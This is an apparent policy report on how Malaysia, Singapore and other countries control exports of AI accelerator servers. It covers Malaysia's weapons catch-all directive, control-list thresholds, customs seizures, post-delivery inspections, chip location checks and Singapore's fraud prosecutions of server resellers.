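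### Why MITI used a weapons clause

MITI presented the directive as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add AI chips to the Strategic Items List. It used a directive partly because this was faster: the Controller can sign one, whereas changing the list takes a ministerial order. A new edition of the list had come into force on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive, but it did not include the American thresholds.

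Malaysia probably also had a political reason for not listing the chips. MITI says the list reflects the requirements of the international export-control groups and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Neither requires controls on AI accelerators. Listing them would mean adopting another country's unilateral standard as Malaysian law and requiring a permit for every shipment. A catch-all directive let the government act against smuggling under an obligation it already accepted.

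The clause is poorly suited to controlling the trade that worries the United States. Under the directive's plain words, a Malaysian dealer who knows that a Chinese internet company will use its accelerators to train a chatbot need not notify MITI, provided neither the buyer nor the use has any link to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie thought it remained to be seen whether MITI would give such sales extra scrutiny. The clause does not cover ordinary military uses either, unless the equipment counts as a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction.

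The second half of the definition extends the clause somewhat by covering transactions with people engaged in weapons work. A Chinese institute that designs missiles is covered even if it wants the servers for weather forecasting. Prosecutors would still have to show what the Malaysian seller knew, or had reason to believe, about the institute, which is hard when the servers go through two trading companies first.

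The act also leaves out several kinds of transaction. It regulates goods that leave Malaysia or pass through it, so a data-centre company in Johor can sell its accelerators to another firm in Malaysia without a Malaysian permit. It can also rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet, because the hardware never crosses a border. Since 2017, brokering has meant arranging deals to transfer items from one foreign country to another. The bill requires brokers to register only for strategic items, although MITI's overview of the act also mentions unlisted ones. A broker in Kuala Lumpur who arranges a shipment of unlisted accelerators from Singapore to Hong Kong may therefore not need to register.

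The act also does not create a record of who imports accelerators. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that "we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list to enforce* (2026). Malaysia has asked the US government for a list of importers. A permit officer who sees only outgoing shipments cannot tell whether servers that entered the country are still there.

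Section 8 of the bill also lets the minister restrict shipments to a named company, which would avoid the question of weapons use in individual sales. If he names it a restricted end user, any shipment of strategic or unlisted items to it needs a special permit. If he names it a prohibited end user, nobody may ship it those items at all. MITI's published notices of these designations concern people and organisations under UN sanctions, such as a North Korean entity in 2014. After the United States put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List in November 2026, Malaysia instead told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with them.

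Malaysia does not appear to have added AI chips to the Strategic Items List since the directive. MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*, an index of the rules made under the act, lists the June 2025 edition as the latest. MITI's notices up to 9 October 2026, which are on the same page as its *Invitation to STA 2010 Client's Day and STA 2010 Clinic (Southern Region)*, do not include a newer one. Recent editions came out in 2021, 2023 and 2025, so the next may be due in 2027. The law firm Donovan & Ho mentions amendments to the act itself that were planned for 2026, after a public consultation in January 2025.

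Listing the chips would help honest traders because MITI promises to process applications under the ordinary list within five working days, whereas the directive requires 30 days' notice. Since December 2025, companies with an approved internal compliance programme have been able to apply for permits covering several shipments of AI chips, which makes the difference smaller for large firms.

### What Malaysia told the World Trade Organization

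World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid governments from restricting exports by means other than duties and taxes. Members that use other restrictions must notify the WTO and give a legal justification. Malaysia notified its chip controls on 17 July 2026, and the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) records them as "non-automatic licensing", meaning that officials may refuse a licence. It describes the chips as "unlisted strategic goods", further evidence that they were not on the list a year after the directive.

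In its justification, Malaysia cites Article XX(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which allows measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It also cites the security exception in Article XXI, as well as Resolution 1540. In the WTO's *Malaysia #6424 (v.3)* (2023), it gave a similar justification for its ordinary list of strategic goods and added the protection of public morals.

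This is a strong defence of the directive as written. Few governments would argue that Malaysia must let accelerators go to a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Article XXI expressly protects action a member takes under its UN obligations to maintain peace and security.

The legal grounds Malaysia has notified are a much weaker defence of the blanket permit in MITI's press statement. Stopping an internet company from buying servers does little to protect life or health, and Resolution 1540 has nothing to do with such purchases. Malaysia would have to argue that its own essential security was at stake, perhaps because it risked losing access to American technology. A permit that covered every accelerator would please the US government more, but it could be challenged, most obviously by China.

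### Whether ordinary control lists already cover AI servers

Some servers are probably already on the Strategic Items List, contrary to the assumption so far that AI accelerators are unlisted. Baker McKenzie advised exporters to check whether their products already met a description in the list, since a listed item needs a permit whatever its intended use.

The relevant entry is 4A003, for computers, which countries copy from the Wassenaar Arrangement's list. It measures them by adjusted peak performance (APP):

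APP = sum over all processors of (W × R)

R is a processor's top 64-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which the list defines with old supercomputers in mind, and 0.3 for all other processors. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the current Wassenaar limit is 70 WT.

The H100 reaches 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its fastest units. With the lower weight, an eight-chip server comes to:

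8 × 67 × 0.3 ≈ 161 WT

That is more than twice the limit. If an exporter counted only the H100's ordinary 64-bit units, which perform 34 trillion operations per second, the total would still exceed the limit, at about 82 WT. The server's general-purpose processors would add only a little.

NVIDIA has since cut the 64-bit hardware from some of its chips to make room for the short number formats that AI models use, which sharply lowers those chips' APP.

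| Eight-chip server | 64-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Server APP (WT) | Above 70 WT? | TPP per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 161 | Yes | 15,832 |
| B200 | 37 | 89 | Yes | About 36,000 |
| B300 | About 1.25 | 3 | No | At least 36,000 |

The B300 is the most powerful of the three for AI, but its server has about one-fiftieth of the H100 server's APP. Even with the higher weight of 0.9, the B300 server would reach only 9 WT. A government that relied on this entry alone would require permits for the older machines but not for the newest.

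The result for the H100 server also depends on counting its eight chips together. A single H100 has an APP of about 20 WT, far below the limit. The list's rules combine the performance of processors that work simultaneously and share memory, but not of those linked only by an ordinary network. The chips in an eight-chip server can read one another's memory over fast direct links, so they should count as one computer. The entry also covers some assemblies designed to be combined into a computer above the limit, which makes it harder to avoid the permit requirement by shipping the parts separately. A single accelerator for a standard server slot would probably not need a permit.

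Other entries on the list may also apply. Many servers have built-in encryption, which is listed separately, though widely sold products can be exempt.

MITI seems to have noticed the overlap but not resolved it. One of the directive's categories, 4A003.u, covers goods "specified in 4A003" of the 2025 list that also meet the AI thresholds. These goods are already on the list, so they cannot be unlisted items under the act. The guideline still directs their exporters to the same assessment form as all other exporters.

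The overlap could matter a lot to Malaysia's current investigation. Deputy minister Sim Tze Tzin announced a review under domestic law of whether chips that came through the country had been re-exported (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). If investigators find that eight-chip H100 servers left without a permit, they may have an offence without proving anything about weapons. If the servers held B300s, prosecutors would have to use the catch-all clause and show what the exporter knew.

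### How other countries' laws compare

Singapore had a general law on strategic goods before Malaysia did, and most of the other countries have since written one. The table lists the main features of each law.

| Country | Main law and agency | Control list | Catch-all clause | Movements covered besides exports | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010; MITI | Arms and dual-use goods | Weapons of mass destruction | Transit, transshipment, brokering | Up to 10 years; company fine up to RM20 million |
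| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002; Singapore Customs | Arms and dual-use goods | Weapons of mass destruction | Transit, transshipment, brokering | First offence: up to 2 years; fine up to S$100,000 or three times the goods' value, whichever is greater |
| Thailand | 2019 act on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction; Department of Foreign Trade | Dual-use goods | Weapons of mass destruction | Re-export, transit, transshipment, brokering | Prison and fines, heavier for weapons purposes |
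| Vietnam | Decree 259/2025; Ministry of Industry and Trade for dual-use goods | Arms and dual-use goods | Weapons of mass destruction | Re-export, transit, transshipment | Under separate administrative and criminal laws |
| Philippines | Strategic Trade Management Act 2015; Strategic Trade Management Office | Arms, dual-use and nationally controlled goods | Mainly weapons of mass destruction | Import, re-export, transit, transshipment, brokering, change of end user | Roughly 6 to 12 years and fines of 1–5 million pesos |
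| Indonesia | No single law; trade ministry and customs | No general dual-use list | No general clause | Customs rules only | Under customs and trade laws |
| India | Foreign trade act of 1992 and weapons act of 2005; Directorate General of Foreign Trade | SCOMET list of arms and dual-use goods | Weapons of mass destruction | Re-export, transit, transshipment, brokering | Fines up to five times the goods' value; up to life in prison for the gravest weapons offences |
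| Brazil | Law 9,112 of 1995; an interministerial commission | Nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods | Limited | Mainly exports and related services | 1 to 4 years; fine up to twice the goods' value |

Singapore's law closely resembles Malaysia's and has the same weakness. Its list follows those of the international groups, so an eight-chip H100 server should need a permit, but a B300 server may not. Its catch-all clause also depends on a link to weapons of mass destruction. Some cargo in transit needs a permit only if it belongs to a more sensitive set of goods, which avoids delays at a very busy port. Prosecutors in Singapore have relied on fraud law in the best-known server case.

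The two countries differ most in how they set fines. If a company illegally exports listed servers worth $100 million, a Singaporean court can fine it up to $300 million for a first offence. In Malaysia the maximum is under $5 million, about 5% of the value of the goods. Malaysian courts can imprison individuals for much longer than Singaporean courts can, but a trader who expects only the company to be punished could treat the fine as a business cost. Officials can also seize the goods if they find them before export.

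The Philippines has the broadest law on paper. It covers imports as well as exports, and it also regulates "reassignment", a change in the authorised end user or end use. This resembles the American concept of an in-country transfer, and Malaysia's act has no equivalent. If the Philippine authorities applied both provisions fully to servers, they could find out who had imported a machine and who had it now. But the provisions mainly cover goods on the control list, so they would largely not apply to a server below the APP limit. The Strategic Trade Management Office also began with exports and left some other activities for later.

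India's control list is called SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, and SCOMET's eighth category reproduces the group's dual-use list, including the entry for computers. Indian exporters therefore face the same split between older and newer servers. As a member, India can vote on changes to that entry.

Thailand and Vietnam are newer to this kind of law. Thailand's act dates from 2019, and the Department of Foreign Trade has phased in its controls. As its title suggests, the act is about weapons of mass destruction, so Thai officials would have much the same difficulty as Malaysian ones in stopping ordinary commercial accelerators. Vietnam had only scattered rules until the government issued Decree 259 in October 2025. A decree is quicker to pass and amend than a law, so Vietnam could add AI thresholds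 fairly easily. But a decree cannot create crimes by itself, so prosecutors must rely on offences defined elsewhere in Vietnamese law.

Indonesia and Brazil are the hardest cases for the US approach of asking other governments to stop diversion. Indonesia has separate rules for nuclear material, chemicals and arms, but no general control list to which it could add accelerators. Its customs officers can act against a false declaration, but an exporter who correctly declares a server and its Chinese buyer may not have broken any Indonesian law. Indonesia would probably need new legislation before it could control these exports. Brazil has a permit system, but its lists come mainly from the international groups on nuclear and missile technology, to which it belongs, and from its commitments on chemical and biological weapons. Those lists do not cover the H100 or B300 server as an ordinary commercial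 computer. Brazil's 1995 law defines dual-use goods broadly enough that the interministerial commission could perhaps add accelerators without a new law.

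## Border checks and verification after delivery

A permit requirement does little if officials never notice the shipment. Most of what a customs officer knows about a shipment comes from a declaration by the shipper or its freight forwarder. It lists a tariff code, a short description, the value, the weight, the route, and the name of the consignee (the party due to receive the goods). The declaration does not normally give a chip's total processing performance (TPP), so even an accurate one may leave the officer unsure whether the goods need a permit.

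### Why tariff codes hide AI servers

Countries use tariff codes mainly to charge duty and compile trade statistics. Almost all of them use the Harmonized System, in which the World Customs Organization assigns six-digit codes to all traded goods. AI hardware usually falls under one of three codes, each of which also covers a lot of ordinary equipment.

| Code | Scope | AI hardware | Ordinary goods under the same code |
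|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Computer processing units | Complete accelerator servers | Web servers; desktop computers without a screen |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator cards and boards | Motherboards, fans, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Accelerator chips not yet on a board | Phone processors; controllers for washing machines |

A search of customs records for code 8471.50 returns both B300 servers and office desktops. Governments can add digits after the sixth, so Malaysia could create a national code for servers that exceed its AI thresholds. Honest importers would use it, which would give MITI some of the import data it lacks. Smugglers would still declare the neighbouring code, but a false code would be easier to prosecute than a vague description.

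Value per kilogram is a more useful clue. NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 system weighs about 130 kilograms and costs roughly $300,000, or $2,300 per kilogram. An ordinary server might weigh 25 kilograms and cost $10,000, or $400 per kilogram. An officer who sees four tonnes of "computer parts" worth $9 million, or $2,250 per kilogram, has good reason to open a crate.

A trader who misdeclares the contents of a shipment can also understate its price. Thirty H100 systems weigh 3.9 tonnes, so declaring them at $1.5 million would give a value of about $385 per kilogram, similar to that of ordinary servers. Malaysia and Singapore, like most trading countries, charge no duty on computers and their parts under the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, so customs loses no revenue when someone understates the price and has less reason to dispute it. Weight is harder to fake because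 airlines need to know it to load an aircraft safely.

The consignee and the route may also not reveal the user or the final destination. The consignee is often a freight forwarder or a trading company. If servers fly from Taipei to Jakarta via Kuala Lumpur, someone in Jakarta can send them on to another country under new documents.

An X-ray image would show circuit boards and large heat sinks but probably not the chip model. To identify the chip, an officer has to open the case, read the part numbers and check them against the control thresholds. An engineer can do this quickly, but it is unfamiliar work for an officer who spends most of the day looking for drugs and untaxed cigarettes.

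### Free zones and transit cargo

Malaysia's permit rules apply inside free zones, but the zones make inspection harder. Traders use them to store, repack and combine goods from several senders, so the boxes that leave may not match the boxes that arrived. A forwarder can also receive a crate under one description and send it on under another, and customs will notice only if somebody compares the two descriptions.

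Cargo in transit is also hard to check because it may have no local buyer for officers to question. The sender and the recipient are both abroad, and the only local company involved may be a forwarder that has never opened the crate. The goods may also be due on another flight within hours. Airports compete for this business partly on speed, so customs departments use tip-offs and risk profiles to choose a small share of the cargo to inspect.

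In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from a California company to China through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore.

### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026, officers inspecting cargo at Kuala Lumpur International Airport found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. The servers had arrived by air in the airport's free zone, described as "computer components", with Malaysia listed as a transit point. Customs announced the seizure on 26 June and valued the servers at RM52.9 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Initial investigations found that the servers were bound for another Asian country.

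Officers found 30 more servers in the free zone on 15 October. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that they were declared as electronic components and that customs valued them at RM49.5 million (about US$12 million). They too had come from one Asian country and were bound for another.

The average value per server was about RM735,000 (roughly $180,000) in June and RM1.65 million (roughly $400,000) in October, both converted at October's exchange rate. The October figure fits a recent eight-chip server, while the June machines may have been older or had fewer chips. These inferences are rough because officials did not explain how they valued the servers.

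Aspalila Ag Tuah, who was the airport's customs director in October, linked both shipments to one syndicate and to at least five cases worth more than RM100 million in total. The two announced seizures add up to RM102.4 million, so the other cases were probably much smaller.

Officials say that both shipments needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act and didn't have one. That offence may be hard to prove, because the directive on AI chips depends on knowledge or suspicion of a link to weapons of mass destruction. The false description is a simpler basis for a case, since a prosecutor could show that a crate declared as components held complete servers and would not have to prove anything about weapons. MITI has warned that giving customs false information about such goods is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. It would still matter who wrote the description, since a forwarder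 may have copied it from a foreign sender's invoice.

The government has withheld most of the facts that would help outsiders judge the cases. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that officials had not identified the chip manufacturer, the final recipient or the country the October shipment came from, and would not name its destination. Nothing officials have released establishes that it was China, though that is an obvious possibility. Without knowing the chip model, outsiders also cannot tell whether the servers were on Malaysia's ordinary control list or whether prosecutors must rely on the directive.

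In each case, a Malaysian company had facilitated the shipment, and customs called it in to assist the investigation. No charges appear to have followed by early December 2026.

The seizures show that Malaysian officers can find AI servers behind a false declaration, but not how often they do. Customs has not explained why officers opened these particular crates. If they acted on a tip-off about one syndicate, the seizures would be weak evidence that routine screening works. The same officers also have to look for drugs. On 10 June, five days after they found the 72 servers, they seized 4,760 vape cartridges laced with methamphetamine from inside computer casings.

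### Malaysia's review of past shipments

In November the government began looking for chips that might already have left the country. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". But three days later MITI was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had since gone abroad, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The wider review that the deputy minister announced on 19 November covers chips "brought into or routed through the country", as Alhadjri and Zain put it.

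Investigators start with poor records. Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to disclose their end users. Customs can search exports under the code for computers, but that will produce a long list of mostly ordinary machines, and a smuggler's shipment may be under a different code.

The directive dates only from July 2025, which could also limit what the review achieves. A company that imported individual H100 cards early that year and sent them abroad in June may not have broken Malaysian export law, even if the sale violated American law, because such cards are probably not on the ordinary control list. Investigators would need to find a false customs declaration or show that the ordinary catch-all clause applied.

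Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of importers. The News International reports that officials could use it to track shipments in a public registry. A list of serial numbers would help even more, because inspectors could then look for particular machines in a data centre. Without serial numbers, they can confirm that a building contains servers but not that it contains all the servers its operator bought.

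MITI already visits data centres, including those where Speedmatrix rents space. In AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the ministry describes these visits as routine monitoring and denies that they cleared the company. This distinction is sensible because an official can tour a working data centre without learning whether half of its original servers have been removed.

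### Inspections after delivery

In a post-shipment verification, officials visit to check that exported goods are at the declared place and with the declared user. BIS does this through export control officers at American embassies and consulates, with help from other embassy staff and visiting agents. An officer selects a shipment and arranges access with the consignee, and often with the host government. On site, the officer counts the machines, compares their serial numbers with the seller's records and asks how they are being used.

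The American officer has no police powers abroad. If a company in Johor refuses entry, the officer cannot get a Malaysian search warrant, and the Malaysian government can decide whether to allow the visit. In its November statement, MITI promised independent checks under Malaysian law and cooperation with the American and Singaporean authorities, but said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

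BIS can restrict exports to a company it cannot verify, even if the company was willing to be inspected and its government refused. It can put the company on its Unverified List, which takes away licence exceptions and requires extra paperwork from suppliers. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, a host government that prevents a check has 60 days to allow it before BIS adds the company to that list. If the check is still blocked after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which is much more damaging.

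In 2024 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad to do this work, and the one in Singapore covered Australia and most of Southeast Asia. If each visit took two working days, visiting Malaysia's 117 approved data-centre projects once would take one officer 234 days, or about a full working year.

Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that Congress added $44 million for BIS's work against illicit exports and provided for officers in Taiwan and Finland. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the number of people working on export controls. A post in Taiwan makes sense because so many servers originate there, but it would not directly add inspectors in Malaysia or Thailand.

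Those inspectors should at least be able to learn which sites to visit from the licence applications and shipment reports that the November 2026 US rule requires. For most Malaysian buyers, BIS previously had no application naming the site and no licence conditions that let it demand a visit.

Sellers can also check buyers before anything ships. Gerut describes a case in which prosecutors allege three people faked end-user certificates and invented buyers in Thailand to get NVIDIA chips to China. In October 2023 one of them allegedly ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing controlled chips, for $170 million. One company's compliance checks stopped that purchase and a later attempt to buy 500 servers. If the allegations are true, those checks stopped servers worth several times as much as the two Malaysian seizures combined.

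### How dummy servers can defeat an inspection

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, about a hundred times the value of the two Kuala Lumpur seizures. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two associates, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. The company is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that a buyer in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as though for its own use and that the group then sent them to customers in China.

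Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for inspections by setting up "dummy" servers with false serial numbers, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. An inspector who counted the machines and read the labels could have found the right number of servers with the right serial numbers, while the real servers were in China.

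Sun has since pleaded guilty, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The four counts include obstruction of justice and conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). FDD described Chang as a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

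Dummy servers can pass an inspection that treats a label as proof of what is inside the box. An inspector can do better by choosing a few machines at random, having the operator switch them on and reading the identity stored electronically in each chip. A data centre's electricity bills would also soon reveal dummies, because a thousand eight-chip H100 servers under heavy load draw about 10 megawatts, while a thousand dummies draw almost nothing. The power test fails for servers in a warehouse, where the owner can plausibly claim that they are waiting for installation.

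Giving short notice of an inspection also helps, but it conflicts with the need to arrange access through a host government. Even a perfect inspection shows only where the machines were that day.

Insiders can also falsify the records that inspectors rely on. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over allegedly forged documents for server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) reports that they include a senior manager at NVIDIA and two Taiwan-based employees of Super Micro. If an employee of the seller helps forge the paperwork, comparing the buyer's documents with the seller's will not reveal much.

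### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove its own location without a visit. A test server at a known address sends the chip an unpredictable number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time puts an upper limit on the distance:

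maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space. If the chip's reply reaches the server 5 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip can be at most 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 500 kilometres. The lower limit holds only if the signal travels through fibre all the way, because microwave and satellite links can be faster.

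Someone hiding a chip's location can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because a chip that really is in Johor might reply slowly if its network is busy or the cable takes a long route. The time the chip needs to sign the number also matters, since 2 milliseconds of processing adds 300 kilometres to the distance limit. Using several test servers narrows the possible area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

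How well reply times can verify a chip's location depends on how far the country is from China. Hainan, the closest large part of China to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal from a test server in Singapore needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip in Johor or Kuala Lumpur should be able to reply much faster than that. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to reply to a server there in well under a millisecond to prove that it was still in Vietnam. A 5-millisecond reply could come from the Chinese city of Nanning.

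The method relies on the secret key staying in the chip. If someone extracted the key, a cheap computer in Johor could respond in place of an accelerator in Shenzhen. Extraction should be very difficult on a well-designed chip, but smugglers would have a strong reason to pay for it. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, so officials have to decide whether it is in storage, broken or in China. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a data centre in Johor could pass every test while renting all its computing power to a Chinese company.

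NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips hold the kind of key that location checks need, which they already use to prove to customers that they are genuine. The company has reportedly built optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delay, starting with its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Data-centre operators install the software themselves. Honest operators might well do so to reassure their suppliers, but smugglers won't unless they are forced to.

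In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements in one US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that in private technical discussions NVIDIA's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it is technically plausible.

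### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It is now part of the annual defence bill, whose negotiated text came out on 8 December 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, said the next day that the defence bill was going to the House Rules Committee and then to both chambers for final votes. Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new export controls within days.

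The act may not lead to signal-delay checks. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March requires a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, but it lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds. The options include on-site audits and location signals, and Newsroom America also lists company attestations. An attestation is only as reliable as the company that signs it, and the Super Micro case suggests how a dishonest buyer could pass an audit.

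Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give an operator time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but the point about advance notice is sound. The Commerce Department could address it by requiring unannounced visits, which the word "periodic" doesn't rule out.

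The March text also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and obliges it to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". If the president signs the bill in December 2026 with those terms intact, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. The requirement would apply to chips when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them, so a server that reached Johor in 2025 and stays with the same owner for the same use would probably not need a mechanism. It would need one if the owner later sold it lawfully, but if the owner smuggled it out, the seller's serial numbers and an inspector's visit might still be the only way to discover that it was missing.

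## Singapore's use of fraud law

When a server disappears after delivery, investigators need an offence they can prove. Police in Singapore have mostly accused traders of lying to the companies that sold them the servers. This follows from ministers' repeated statements since early 2025 that Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country adopts unilaterally, but will prosecute companies that break Singaporean law to get round them.

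Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that companies should "take into account" any foreign export rules that apply to their business. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* adds that Singapore Customs repeated the message in a circular that April. This is an expectation, not a legal duty. A Singaporean dealer who sells accelerators to a company in Shenzhen without deceiving anyone may be breaking American law but is not committing fraud. Singapore's permit rules could still apply.

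The policy also lets the government avoid taking sides. In March 2025 K Shanmugam, then minister for home affairs and for law, said the policy applied to all of Singapore's trading partners. A prosecution therefore punishes dishonesty rather than trade with China.

### What prosecutors must prove

The main charge is fraud by false representation, under section 424B of the Penal Code. The section came into force on 28 July 2023 and covers fraud connected with contracts for goods or services (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2023). The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

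Suppose a company in Singapore orders fifty servers from Dell and states that it will run them in its own data centre, although it has already agreed to sell them to a trader in Kuala Lumpur. Prosecutors must prove that the company made a false statement and acted "fraudulently or dishonestly". Under the text in Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*, they do not have to prove that the false statement was material, so they need not show that Dell would otherwise have refused the order. A note on the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* cites the Libor scandal, in which bankers manipulated a benchmark interest rate and it was hard to prove that victims had relied on the false figures.

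Dell would have received the full price, so it might not have lost any money. That should not defeat the charge, because the Penal Code's definition of "fraudulently" includes deceiving someone to gain an advantage. Getting servers that the buyer could not have got honestly is clearly an advantage.

Prosecutors in a fraud case can avoid much of what makes export cases difficult. They do not need to know the chip's total processing performance (TPP) or show a breach of US law. They also do not need to show a link to weapons of mass destruction, as a Malaysian prosecutor must under the AI chip directive. If the lie was about who would use the servers, prosecutors may not need to know where the servers ended up.

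Intent will probably be harder to prove. A company that bought servers for itself and sold them a year later, after its plans changed, did not lie to Dell. Prosecutors would look for a quick resale, or an order that the next buyer placed before the company bought the servers.

The section also covers failing to disclose information, but only where the person has a legal duty to do so. A buyer who stays silent because the seller never asked about the end user has probably committed no offence. Sellers ask largely because US law can punish them for ignoring warning signs. Singapore's fraud cases therefore depend partly on US export controls, even though Singapore does not enforce them.

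### The server case

The best-known prosecution began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any government, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Police and customs officers carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and three men faced charges the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group, a set of Singaporean technology companies. The third, Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a company named Luxuriate Your Life. Customs officers were separately investigating possible offences under two laws on customs declarations and trade, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025).

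Shanmugam described the case as "unrelated" to speculation about evading US export controls, although officials believed the Dell and Super Micro servers sent on to Malaysia might contain controlled NVIDIA chips. That description is more accurate for the charges and the source of the tip-off than for the servers.

Prosecutors added charges on 6 March. In the charge sheets, they accused the men of falsely promising that the servers would go only to the authorised consignee or end users, according to *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. A week later prosecutors told the court that the alleged offences involved more than $390 million. They linked about $250 million of this to Wei and Woon. The remaining $140 million or so presumably relates to Li.

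The $390 million is about 16 times the value of the servers that Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur airport in June and October 2026. It appears to be the value of the purchases in question. It is not an estimate of the suppliers' losses, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that servers worth that much reached China.

The investigation covered 22 people and companies, and new charges came slowly. Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, became the fourth defendant in April 2026, more than a year after the raids, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July prosecutors charged four companies and added the Taiwanese firm Asus to the suppliers allegedly deceived. The alleged lies about Aperia began in November 2023, less than four months after section 424B came into force, and continued until February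 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

The accusations against Li differ slightly. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that Li allegedly posed as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out. A supplier would find that plausible, since many data-centre companies lease out servers they own.

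| Defendant | Role | Main charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | Fraud; money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | Fraud; money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | Fraud; money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud; fraudulent trading |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi; chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | Consenting to the two companies' money laundering |
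| Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Aperia Group companies | Fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Li's company | False representation |
| Superphi, NJ Global Financial | Buyers of servers from Aperia International | Apparently money laundering |

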